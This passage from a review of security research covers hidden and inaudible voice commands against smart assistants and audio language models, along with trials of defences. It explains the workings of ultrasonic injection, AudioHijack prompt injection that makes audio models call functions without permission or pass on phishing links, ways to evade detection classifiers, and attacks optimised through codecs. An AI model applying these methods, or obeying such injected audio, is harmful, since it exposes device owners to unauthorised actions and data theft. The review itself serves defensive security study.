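Abdullah and colleagues may therefore be right that people can't understand their samples, but the evidence is indirect. Rough-sounding speech can still be intelligible. *Temporal Resolution Needed for Auditory Communication* notes that listeners clearly hear clicks at the edges of reversed pieces unless the edges are smoothed, and that people can understand speech despite these clicks.

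Ng and Lee wrote in 2021 that the effect of reversal in pieces shorter than 20 milliseconds "has not been well understood", and planned listening tests of their own. Abdullah and colleagues' samples are online without the text, so it would be easy to play them to people who have never seen the words.

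## Tests on assistants and voice agents in use

Most successes so far came in tests with audio files, open models or phones sold before 2017. An assistant in use also has a microphone, a wake-word detector and any filtering its maker has built in. Any of these can stop a sound that the speech recogniser would accept.

### Old attacks on newer assistants

For *A Practical Survey on Emerging Threats from AI-driven Voice Attacks*, Yuanda Wang, Qiben Yan and two colleagues repeated several published attacks on commercial systems in 2023. They made new commands by rebuilding speech from its MFCCs, as Carlini and colleagues had done in 2016, and by distorting the waveform, as Abdullah and colleagues had done in 2019. They sent the files to the transcription services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and played them to five voice assistants from a portable loudspeaker, at about 75 decibels and 50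 centimetres from the microphone.

The table gives successes out of ten.

| Distortion | Files: Google, Amazon, Microsoft | Google Home | Amazon Echo | Cortana | Siri | Bixby |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt from MFCCs | 9, 9, 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Short pieces reversed | 9, 8, 10 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Duration halved | 5, 5, 7 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed and halved | 0, 0, 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
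| Half of the phases randomised | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As files, 78 of 150 attempts worked, or 52 per cent. Over the air, 15 of 250 did, or 6 per cent.

Some of the distorted commands that the systems recognised may also have been intelligible to people. The researchers ran no listening test, but they computed a standard intelligibility score by comparing each distorted recording with the clean one. They took a score above 0.5 as a sign that people might make out the words, and the rebuilt commands averaged 0.57. The reversed commands scored 0.42, but they were reversed in pieces of 5 milliseconds, and people understand speech reversed in pieces that short well, according to Adolfi and colleagues. Only the random-phase commands scored near zero (0.06), and no system recognised any of them.

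The wake word was another obstacle. None of the recognisers correctly transcribed an obfuscated "Alexa" or "OK Google", though they did well on longer phrases such as "turn on airplane mode", where some words help to identify the others. In 2016 the obfuscated "OK Google" had been the most successful of the three phrases. The survey does not explain how an Echo could accept two or three commands out of ten if no obfuscated wake word worked. Presumably the researchers woke it some other way. If so, an attacker using only obfuscated sound would have failed every time.

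### Why the assistants ignored them

The researchers offer two explanations. Playing a sound through the air degrades it, and makers design assistants to ignore noisy audio so that they don't wake by accident.

Researchers played recordings of the owner's real wake phrase together with white noise to Google Home, Siri and Bixby. All three woke reliably when the voice was at least 15 decibels above the noise. At 5 decibels, Google Home still woke 70 per cent of the time, Siri 20 per cent and Bixby never. An assistant that does not respond to a real voice in noise will probably also not respond to a command that has been turned into something like noise. The drawback for the owner is that Siri and Bixby were also the hardest to wake from a distance or in a noisy room.

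The effect of playback is harder to isolate because Google Home and Google's transcription service may use different recognisers, which could also explain the difference in their results. Recording the played sounds and sending the recordings to the transcription service would have separated the two causes.

Ten attempts per method is also a small number. A method that worked a quarter of the time would still fail all ten attempts in about one test out of 18. The result for Siri is stronger across the five methods combined, since all 50 attempts failed.

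Attacks hidden in clear audio did little better. Devil's Whisper, which hides commands in music, worked in ten out of ten attempts on Google's and Microsoft's services and two out of ten on Amazon's when submitted as an audio file, but it failed over the air on all five assistants. The assistants recognised a plain spoken command mixed into the music at the same power, so the music itself did not cause the failures. The researchers suspect that the assistants' preprocessing removes the hidden changes. Two attacks designed with full access to versions of DeepSpeech failed in every test, which fits Abdullah and colleagues' finding that optimised sounds almost never transfer to other systems.

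SMACK was the only method that fooled Siri, succeeding in three attempts out of ten, and it also fooled Google Home in four. It changes the rhythm and intonation of clear speech, and the false transcript has to sound much like the real words. In one example, the assistant hears "typhoon is coming" as "an iPhone is coming". In these tests, none of the unintelligible sounds or commands hidden in music fooled Siri.

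### AudioHijack

People also give audio language models recordings to summarise or identify, and an attacker may have tampered with a recording first.

Meng Chen and colleagues describe an attack called AudioHijack in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, published in April 2026. The attacker alters a recording that someone else will later give to a model with a question. The attacker doesn't know the question and can't change it.

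A program adjusts the recording until the model's answer contains text the attacker chose. That text can be a refusal, a false claim, a link or a call to a software function. When the model writes a function call, the software around it carries it out. The attack goes further than the noise Sadasivan and colleagues made for Qwen2-Audio, which only got the model to write out a command.

To make the recording work with questions not known in advance, the program optimises it against many different questions at once. It also favours changes that increase the model's attention to the recording. Attention here means the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next word. Chen and colleagues found that in failed attacks, the user's question tended to receive more attention than the recording. The program alters the recording by passing short stretches of it through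 filters that resemble the echo of a room and adjusting those filters, rather than by adding noise.

The method requires full access to a model, which Chen and colleagues had for 13 open models. They tested each altered recording with 100 questions they had not used to make it. For behaviours that involve no software functions, such as refusing to help or passing on a phishing link, the average success rate across the models ranged from 84 to 94 per cent, depending on the behaviour.

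The researchers tested function calls on only three of the models, with average success rates from 79 to 96 per cent. The paper's headline range of 79 to 96 per cent for 13 models combines these results with the other set. The most harmful task, reading the user's calendar and emailing its contents to the attacker, had the lowest average. Voxtral-Mini, from the French company Mistral AI, completed that task only 59 per cent of the time. When it failed, it was often because it had asked the user for confirmation before sending the email.

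SpeechGPT was much harder to hijack than the other models, with attack success rates of 15 to 42 per cent. It encodes sound using a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, which probably leaves an attacker too few ways to adjust the input. Using tokens offers little protection by itself, since the attack worked about as well on two other token-based models, which have vocabularies of more than 16,300, as on models that use continuous vectors.

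### What the user would hear

A user would hear an AudioHijack recording as the original audio with some added echo, not as noise or the attacker's text. To measure how well the changes were hidden, Chen and colleagues used five recordings of speech, five of everyday sounds and five of music. If the original is an everyday sound or music without singing, the result contains no intelligible speech but does not sound suspicious.

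Chen and colleagues used computed measures instead of a controlled listening test, and found that the changes averaged about 29 to 30 decibels below the recording. They compared each altered recording with a version of the original that already had natural echo, so these figures leave out the echo itself, which a user who knew the original might notice.

Attacks are easier when the audio can sound odd. According to the paper, Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already planted instructions in two models in 2023 by altering sounds without limiting how audible the changes were.

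### Voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral

Chen and colleagues tried the recordings on three commercial models, one offered through Microsoft Azure and two by Mistral AI. For each kind of behaviour, they chose 50 attempts that had succeeded on an open model.

| Behaviour | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying that it can hear the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
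| Refusing the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Stating false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Passing on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on another character | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Calling functions without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |
| Average | 75% | 72% | 45% |

Leaving out recordings that failed on the open model raises these rates, since those recordings would probably have failed here too. The link between the open and commercial models matters more. The attack used the versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral Mini that Microsoft and Mistral have published. Voxtral Small shares only its audio encoder with the model used for the attack, and its average success rate is much lower. None of the three tests shows how well AudioHijack would work on a commercial model whose maker has published no related model.

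The function calls included web searches for sensitive topics, downloads from an address the attacker chose and emails containing the user's information. They were unauthorised in that the user had not asked for them. But Chen and colleagues defined the functions themselves and used placeholder addresses and no personal data. A finished product might ask for confirmation or block some of these calls.

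The researchers sent every recording as a file through the companies' official interfaces. They did not play any to a phone or smart speaker, and they list tests on real devices as future work. AI-Radar's *Voice AI Systems Under Attack* reports that the team also injected audio into a live voice chat, but the paper describes no such trial, so no success rate is available.

That limits the attack less than it would on a smart speaker, because people upload videos and meetings to these models, and some agents fetch audio from web pages without being asked. The attacker doesn't have to alter the whole recording. Altering a 15-second stretch of a ten-minute clip made the smallest open model respond that it heard nothing 58 per cent of the time, and altering a 30-second stretch raised that to 89 per cent.

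AudioHijack doesn't contradict the 2023 results. Distorted files also often worked against the transcription services then, and most of the failures came when the same sounds were played over the air to an assistant.

### Commands carried on ultrasound

Attackers have had more success over the air with commands that people can't hear. In *DolphinAttack*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) shifted ordinary spoken commands above 20,000 hertz, the upper limit of human hearing, and relied on the microphone to shift them back.

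A perfect microphone would produce an output proportional to the sound pressure. Real ones add a small part proportional to the square of the pressure. Let m(t) be the recorded command, f an ultrasonic frequency and B the strength of the squared part. The attacker plays the sound s(t), and the squared part B·s(t)² leaves the second line once a filter has removed the high frequencies:

s(t) = (1 + m(t)) · cos(2πft)

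B·s(t)² → (B/2) · (1 + 2m(t) + m(t)²)

This follows from the identity cos²x = (1 + cos 2x)/2, because the filter removes the cos 2x part. The middle term equals B·m(t), which is the command. The constant 1 carries no sound, and m(t)² is distortion. If m(t) stays between −0.2 and 0.2, the distortion is at most a tenth as large as the 2m(t) term.

The filter meant to keep high frequencies out of the recogniser doesn't block the command, because the squaring happens earlier, in the microphone and its amplifier. When the sound reaches the filter, the command is already at the normal pitch of a voice.

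To check that the result still resembled speech, Zhang and colleagues compared the MFCCs of a synthetic "Hey" with those of two recordings of it, one made by playing the word normally and the other by playing it as ultrasound. By a common measure of distortion, the normal recording differed from the original by 3.1 and the ultrasonic one by 7.6. They cite 8 as the usual limit for speech that recognisers can accept, so the ultrasonic recording was just within it.

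In this attack, the recogniser correctly identifies a spoken command, which anyone could hear by playing back the microphone's recording. Training the recogniser to reject noise that resembles speech would therefore not stop the attack.

### How far the ultrasound reached

Zhang and colleagues tested 16 kinds of device, using a laboratory signal generator and a special loudspeaker. The table gives the greatest distances at which the attacks worked on some of them. Before testing the commands, the researchers woke the assistant by hand.

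| Device | Wake word | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Echo | 165 cm | 165 cm |
| iPhone 4s | 110 cm | 175 cm |
| Apple Watch | 164 cm | 111 cm |
| iPad mini 4 | 51 cm | 92 cm |
| Galaxy S6 edge | 56 cm | 36 cm |
| iPhone 7 Plus | 12 cm | 18 cm |
| iPhone 6s | 12 cm | 4 cm |
| Audi Q3 (car) | not tested | 10 cm |

Siri accepted a command from 175 centimetres on one iPhone but from only 4 centimetres on another. Microphone differences probably explain most of the gap, though the phones also ran different versions of Apple's software. In parallel work at Princeton University, Song and Mittal's *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reported attacks that succeeded every time on an Android phone at 3 metres and 80 per cent of the time on an Amazon Echo at 2 metres.

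An attacker who turns up the volume to extend the range makes part of the command audible, because loudspeakers and the air distort strong ultrasound. Researchers avoided this by dividing the signal among many small loudspeakers. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) describes an array that reached Alexa and Google's assistant from up to 7.6 metres.

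Shifting a voice to an ultrasonic frequency does not always make it inaudible, because the shifted signal spreads both above and below that frequency. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a voice 6,000 hertz wide needs a carrier frequency above 26,000 hertz to stay entirely out of hearing. Most of the carriers that worked best in their tests were lower, so a child or young adult close to the loudspeaker might have heard something, though not intelligible words.

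### Newer phones and speakers

Ultrasonic commands still worked on much newer devices in 2025. Ning, He and colleagues built a transmitter that fits in a travel bag (*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials*, 2025). It has 12 small loudspeakers behind a 3D-printed structure that blocks audible leakage and concentrates the ultrasound into a beam. They tested it with the command "Send a message to Jack" on 12 devices, including an iPhone 14 Pro and a fifth-generation Echo Dot.

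The attack had an average success rate of 76 per cent at 8.85 metres, and 90 per cent on the iPhone 14 Pro at 9.2 metres. Without the structure, the same loudspeakers had an average range of only 2.72 metres. When volunteers walked briskly with the target devices in their pockets, the attack still worked at least half the time from 4.1 metres.

Ning and colleagues also asked 42 people aged 8 to 30 to listen in a very quiet room. A few heard faint or indistinct sounds, but only within half a metre of the transmitter. This is better evidence of concealment than studies of distorted commands usually offer, because the children in the group should hear high frequencies well. But walls, windows and curtains weaken the beam so much that it can't easily reach a device in a closed room.

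Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SUAD*, sent the ultrasound through a table instead. They fixed a small transmitter under the tabletop, hidden from the owner of a phone lying on the table. Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which distorts the command, so they trained a speech generator to compensate in advance. Across six phones, including a Galaxy S24 and a Huawei Mate X6, the median success rate was above 89.8 per cent for waking the assistant and above 82.8 per cent for commands. On a wooden table, the attack worked at least half the time up to 158 centimetres away. The training recordings came from the same table materials as the tests, so success rates might be lower on other materials.

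### Getting the owner's voice right

Some assistants wake only for their owner's voice, so an attacker must get past that check as well as restore the sound. In 2017, Zhang and colleagues trained Siri on one synthetic voice and played it "Hey Siri" in 89 others. It woke for 35 of them, or 39 per cent.

By 2023 Siri seemed stricter about whose voice could wake it. Yuanda Wang and colleagues cloned the voices of ten volunteers in the same survey that retested the distorted commands. Clones made from a short sample never woke Siri or Bixby, and at least half of those made with the best commercial method also failed. Alexa did not check who spoke its wake word and required the owner's voice only for private matters such as email or purchases.

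Both 2025 studies used synthetic copies of the owner's voice. Ning and colleagues assumed that an attacker could make one. Liu, Zhu and colleagues needed only about five seconds of recorded speech, and their copies woke both iPhones and Android phones. This result is hard to reconcile with the failures in 2023. Voice cloning improved a great deal in between, which may fully explain the difference, but Liu, Zhu and colleagues had only five volunteers, and the two teams used different software to make the voices.

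Ultrasonic attacks have held up better on newer products than distorted commands have, but they require an attacker to bring special equipment within a few metres of the device or hide it under the table the device sits on.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the attacks described here as tests, on devices set up for the purpose or through companies' official interfaces. These tests show that some of the methods work on products, but not whether anyone has used one against a stranger.

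Ning and colleagues' system turned down the device's volume before giving the command and could delete the records of calls and messages afterwards, so a victim might never find out. An owner who found an unexplained message would probably suspect a stolen password or an accidental activation before suspecting an ultrasonic transmitter. A lack of reports would therefore be fairly weak evidence that nobody has tried such an attack.

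People have set off strangers' assistants with ordinary speech. In April 2017 an actor in a Burger King television advertisement said "OK Google, what is the Whopper burger?", and Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms began to read out the Wikipedia article about it. Everyone in the room could hear the stunt, but it reached many homes at once without distortion, optimisation or special equipment. Someone could also use ordinary speech to command a speaker in an empty room.

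## Trials of defences

A device maker can notify the owner when the device accepts a command, detect suspicious sounds, alter all audio before recognition, check who is speaking, or ask for confirmation before acting. Carlini and colleagues tried or analysed most of these defences in 2016, and researchers have since tested many of them on newer models. Most trials used attacks made without the defence in mind, so they show how well a defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

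### Notifying the owner

A beep, a vibration or a flashing light after each command is very easy to add. An attacker could try to silence the beep by playing the same tone half a wavelength out of step. Carlini and colleagues modelled this and found it nearly impossible, even with assumptions that favoured the attacker. A 1,000-hertz tone has a wavelength of about 34 centimetres, so a sound that cancels the beep at one ear may strengthen it at the other.

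Turning down the volume first is easier, and Ning and colleagues' 2025 ultrasonic system did this. A light or vibration would still work, but only if the owner notices and understands it. Carlini and colleagues did not test this on anyone, but they expect owners to get used to these signals, citing research showing that people routinely ignore security warnings. The signal also comes after the device has accepted the command, so it helps most when the owner can still cancel or undo the action.

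### A classifier with 99.8 per cent detection

Carlini and colleagues also trained a program to tell obfuscated commands from normal speech. It measured simple properties of the sound in short slices, took their means and standard deviations, and combined these using logistic regression, which weights each number and returns a probability. The data were recorded American English sentences and versions of them rebuilt from MFCCs, with background noise added to both. They trained the program on nine-tenths of the data and tested it on the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had been tested.

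The classifier caught 99.8 per cent of the obfuscated commands and wrongly flagged 0.2 per cent of the normal ones. A household that gives 20 commands a day would have one wrongly rejected about every 25 days, which is a minor inconvenience. But if only one command in a million were an attack, the classifier would reject about 2,000 genuine commands for each attack it caught. An alarm would therefore be poor evidence of an attack, and a maker could do little more than have the device ignore the command and let the user repeat it.

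The classifier's original test used attacks made by the same method as its training attacks. When Carlini and colleagues tried 51 commands that were optimised for Sphinx and new to the classifier, detection fell to 69.3 per cent, even though nobody had designed the commands to evade it. The classifier also wrongly flagged 0.8 per cent of 569 recordings of people with various accents, four times the original rate.

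In 2021, Yi Wu and colleagues designed an attack, HVAC, to evade such classifiers. They noticed that the classifiers assess a whole recording, although only some parts of it carry the words. They combined normal and obfuscated versions of a command into a hybrid, then changed its speed and pitch to make it harder for people to understand. In tests over the air, the hybrids evaded the classifiers 94.1 per cent of the time on average.

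Mixing normal speech into an obfuscated clip can get it past a classifier, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the classifier measures only a clip's average roughness and flags anything above 5. If normal speech has a roughness of 2 and obfuscated speech has a roughness of 8, a clip that is obfuscated for 40 per cent of its length and normal for the rest averages 4.4, so it passes.

The figures of 99.8 and 94.1 per cent are consistent. High accuracy on known attacks shows that those attacks differ clearly from speech, but the recogniser may be able to understand a command without that difference. A developer who retrained the classifier on hybrids would probably catch many of them, until somebody changed the method again. Carlini and colleagues had warned that commands which keep more of the characteristics of speech would probably defeat their detector.

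In 2019, Abdullah and colleagues dismissed classifiers as "impractical and brittle" because of false alarms, but did not test one. They did test a voice activity detector that used a standard telephony algorithm, and it detected speech in all 36 of the distorted commands they tried. A detector that keeps ordinary noise away from Whisper can therefore be useless against a distorted voice, which still has much of the structure of speech. Such a detector might do better against optimised noise made without any recording.

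Abdullah and colleagues also ran the speech-detection algorithm on two of the rebuilt commands from 2016. It marked nearly everything as speech, including the noise between words. They concluded that systems with such a detector might transcribe those commands less reliably. Two files are little evidence for that, and the detector rejected neither.

### Detecting an attack inside an audio language model

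A newer approach looks for signs of an attack in the model's behaviour. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* tested several versions of this approach against AudioHijack.

The simplest defence was to warn the model. Chen and colleagues added a prompt with examples of harmless and tampered audio, and for most kinds of behaviour the attack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points. Sadasivan and colleagues had earlier found that telling Qwen2-Audio to ignore background noise did not help. When the model checked its own answers for signs of tampering, it caught only 28 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms on 4 per cent of harmless cases. It missed nearly all the attacks that made it refuse a request or deny hearing anything, since such answers don't look malicious.

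Other detectors alter the input slightly and measure how much the output changes, on the theory that optimised sounds are more fragile than real speech. One published method, WaveGuard, filters or resamples the sound, or rounds its samples. It compares transcripts, but an audio language model may answer the input instead of transcribing it, so Chen and colleagues had to adapt the method. They scored it by the probability that a random attack looks more suspicious than a random harmless recording, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. WaveGuard stayed below 60 per cent with every change they tried. Hiding some of the model's audio tokens worked better, at 71 to 85 per cent. But with the threshold set so that missed attacks and false alarms were equally common, this detector still got 21 to 36 per cent of cases wrong.

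AudioHijack works partly by shifting the model's attention from the user's request to the recording, so the most successful detector was a simple classifier trained on the difference in attention between the two. It detected 93 per cent of attacks, and 98 per cent of the inputs it flagged were attacks.

They then tested it against an attacker who knew about it and drew the model's attention less strongly:

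| Attacker | Attacks caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 93% | 98% |
| Aware of the detector | 69% | 90% |

In Chen and colleagues' test, the share of attacks that escaped detection rose from 7 to 31 per cent, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points. If half the test recordings were attacks, the figures imply that the share of harmless recordings wrongly flagged rose from about 2 to nearly 8 per cent. The detector still makes the attack harder, but it needs the model's internal attention weights, so only whoever runs the model can use it.

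### Removing samples at random

An obfuscated command is already close to the limit of what a recogniser can transcribe, so a little more damage may make it unrecognisable. Carlini and colleagues tested this by deleting a random share of the samples in each file and sending the rest to Google's recogniser. If the recogniser treats what remains as a normal recording, keeping 92 per cent of the samples makes the speech about 9 per cent faster and higher in pitch, with many small jumps.

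| Samples kept | Obfuscated commands transcribed correctly | Loss of accuracy on normal speech |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 41.74% | none |
| 92% | 26.60% | 1.06% |
| 80% | 7.49% | 14.35% |

Carlini and colleagues recommend keeping 92 per cent of the samples, but at that setting the recogniser still transcribed almost two-thirds as many obfuscated commands as it did without the filter. This does not support their claim that such filters can be tuned to let normal speech through while "effectively eliminating" hidden commands. Deleting a fifth of the samples works much better, but they think people who depend on voice control would probably find the loss of accuracy unacceptable.

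Deleting samples at random makes an attack harder because the attacker can't know in advance which samples will be removed. But an attacker could run many random deletions on each candidate command and keep the commands that usually survive. Carlini and colleagues did not try this.

### Resampling, noise reduction and compression

Sadasivan and colleagues tried three changes to the noise that makes Qwen2-Audio write "Hey Qwen". They tested both the original file and an iPhone recording of the file played aloud, with ten outputs for each setting.

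| Change before the model receives the sound | Success with the file | Success with the recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Sample rate 20% lower or higher | 100% | 0% |
| Sample rate 40% lower or higher | 0% | 0% |
| Noise reduction at 25, 50 or 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise reduction at 100% | 70% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 1.5 to 12 kilobits a second | 0% | 0% |
| EnCodec at 24 kilobits a second | 50% | 0% |

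The noise was easier to stop after it had been played and recorded than as the original file, probably because the loudspeaker, room and microphone had already altered it, so it could withstand less further change. A defence that works against played sounds may therefore fail against uploaded files.

Raising the sample rate, the number of samples per second, by 20 per cent makes the sound slower and lower if the model still processes the audio at 16,000 samples a second. A 1,000-hertz tone drops to about 833 hertz, a shift of about five of Qwen2-Audio's 128 bands by the usual mel formula. Such a shift seems to have occurred, because converting a file to a higher rate and correctly back again would have left it almost unchanged. Speech should survive a modest shift better than optimised noise, since voices differ in pitch and speed.

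Spectral gating, the noise-reduction method, sets a threshold for each frequency and weakens whatever falls below it. It treats a steady hiss as background noise. Partial reduction makes the sound below the threshold fainter but does not remove it, so the pattern the model responds to may survive. At the 75 per cent setting, for example, a quarter of that sound's amplitude should remain.

EnCodec is a neural codec, a pair of networks that compress sound into a short list of codes and rebuild the sound from them. It rounds the numbers describing the sound in several stages, each of which rounds the error left by the one before. For example, if the first stage can round to 0, 5 or 10, it rounds 7.3 to 5, leaving an error of 2.3. If the next stage can round to −2, 0 or 2, it rounds that error to 2, and the two stages add up to 7. If an attacker changes 7.3 to 7.4, the total is still 7, so the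 rounding removes the change.

These results come from noise with one target phrase. Sadasivan and colleagues did not measure how the changes affect ordinary speech, so the test does not show how much worse the system would work for users. They also did not optimise a new noise to survive any of the three changes. They argue that an attacker could, citing their earlier finding that noise optimised with random time shifts still worked when shifted, while noise made without them failed. The same approach should work for resampling, since the program could average over several sample rates, as other attacks average over rooms. Compression is harder because the rounding prevents the attacker from seeing which way to adjust the sound.

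### Attackers who know about the codec

Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) studied that obstacle in *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, putting three neural codecs in front of small versions of Whisper and wav2vec 2.0. The attacks slightly altered clear speech to cause as many word errors as possible. In the first test, the attacker had full access to the recogniser but ignored the codec.

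| Processing before recognition | Whisper, word errors | wav2vec 2.0, word errors |
|---|---|---|
| None, clean speech | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| None, attacked speech | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Opus, a codec for internet calls | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 5.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 6.3% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 5.2% |

The neural codecs removed most of the attack's damage. With MP3 and Opus, at the very low bit rates used here, wav2vec 2.0 performed worse than with no defence. Too few rounding stages damaged the speech itself and too many preserved the attack, so a middle number looked best.

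Prescott and colleagues then let the attacker optimise through the codec. The codec rounds numbers, and small changes to a number usually leave the rounded result unchanged, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. A standard workaround is to calculate the slope as if the codec returned its input unchanged. This gave a weak attack, which made the defence look better than it was.

Their stronger attack replaces rounding with a weighted average of all the allowed values e, in which the weight of each is proportional to

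exp(−‖r − e‖² / τ)

Here r is the number, or list of numbers, that the codec is about to round. Values closer to r get more weight, and the weights change smoothly as r moves, so the attacker has a slope to follow. The program gradually lowers τ so the average approaches true rounding, and the final test always uses the real codec. The middle setting lost most of its advantage against this attack. A developer who chose a codec based on the first test would have been relying on attackers not knowing about it.

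The study does not show whether EnCodec would stop a noise like the one for "Hey Qwen", because it covers only hidden changes meant to cause errors and leaves attacks with a chosen transcript to future work. Producing an exact phrase through a codec should be harder than causing errors in a transcript. But an attacker would calculate the gradient in the same way, so Sadasivan and colleagues' results of zero are a poor guide to what an informed attacker could do.

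### Adding noise or changing activations

Defenders can also add noise to drown out an attacker's changes. *SPIRIT* (2025) tested this on Qwen2-Audio, against noise optimised to make the model answer harmful requests. Louder white noise blocked more attacks, but the model's score for answer quality fell from 6.77 with no defence to 5.25 with the loudest noise.

*SPIRIT* reports better results from replacing 5 per cent of the language model's activations while it runs. This blocked attacks at a high rate without lowering the quality score. The attacks had a different purpose from the commands discussed here, but they exploit the same sensitivity to optimised noise. An attacker with full access could presumably include the replacement step in the optimisation, as with a codec.

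Purification adds a controlled amount of noise to the sound, then reconstructs clean sound with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise step by step. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) points out that purification can erase the traces a detector uses to recognise fake speech, even when it improves speech recognition. A system that uses both defences should therefore run the detector on the original sound.

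### Checking who is speaking

Speaker verification should stop a stranger's command even if the recogniser understands it. Abdullah and colleagues tested two Microsoft services, and both accepted distorted speech sent as audio files. For the service that identifies speakers, they enrolled 16 people and made ten distorted recordings for each of six of them. For the service that checks a person's identity from a requested phrase, six volunteers each gave three recordings to train it and a fourth to be distorted.

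Every attack distorted a real recording of the victim that the service would have accepted unaltered, so the trial doesn't show that an attacker can pass without the victim's voice. This limitation matters less now than in 2019, because by 2025 voice cloning needed only a few seconds of speech. Nothing makes noise optimised from scratch resemble the victim's voice, so verification might stop it unless the attacker also optimised it to pass verification.

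Carlini and colleagues note that verification sometimes rejects the owner, requires training, and is unsuitable for a speaker shared by a family or for a public kiosk. People who find it annoying may turn it off.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, propose a check that needs no enrolled voice. They studied ten methods of injecting audio instructions while the user is talking to an agent, a system that can operate apps and other software. Some instructions were plain speech in another language or dialect, some were ultrasonic, and some were distorted to resemble background noise. Across the ten methods, Gemini 3 Pro followed the instructions 69.1 per cent of the time in tests with simulated tools.

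One defence separates overlapping sounds into tracks, extracts the characteristics of each voice and checks whether the tracks belong to the same speaker. It detected attacks with up to 96 per cent accuracy, but false alarms rose where many people were talking, as in a busy household or a café. An attacker who knew of the check could imitate the user's voice. The check also seems to offer little protection when nobody else is speaking, because there is no second voice to compare with the noise.

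Checking whether a command comes from a loudspeaker rather than a person would cover more kinds of attack. Abdullah and colleagues discuss a proposal to detect very low frequencies (20 to 60 hertz), which loudspeakers produce and most voices don't. It might have stopped the Burger King advertisement as well as distorted commands. They did not test the proposal, and they warn of false alarms. It could also shut out people who speak through a speech-generating device.

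### Asking before acting

A device can ask for confirmation before it carries out a command, without having to recognise an attack. The answer has to be something an attacker can't supply. If a spoken "yes" is enough, an attacker can play an obfuscated "yes".

Carlini and colleagues considered audio CAPTCHAs as a defence. These are short recordings of digits or letters, distorted in a way meant to stop machines but not people from understanding them. The researchers cut up 50 challenges from each of two popular systems and sent the pieces to Google's recogniser, which perfectly transcribed more than two-thirds of one set and more than half of the other. One system also accepted nearly correct answers. People found the challenges hard too, so the defence inconvenienced users more than attackers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2016.

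Confirmation by a tap on a screen is harder to fake with sound. Requiring a tap makes voice control less convenient, particularly for drivers and people who can't use their hands, so it makes most sense for actions that are harmful or hard to undo, such as sending money, rather than for setting a timer. Liu, Li and colleagues' defence can also prompt the user for a second confirmation when a command looks suspicious.

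Voxtral-Mini tended to request confirmation before sending an email, which made AudioHijack's theft of calendar entries less successful and suggests that confirmation helps. But the model didn't always request it, and an attack that controls the model's output can also make it skip this step. The software that carries out the function calls should therefore request confirmation itself and show the email's actual recipient and contents, because a hijacked model could describe them falsely.

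None of these studies measured how often people would approve an unexpected request without reading it. Users would learn to do this if an agent asked for approval of everything.
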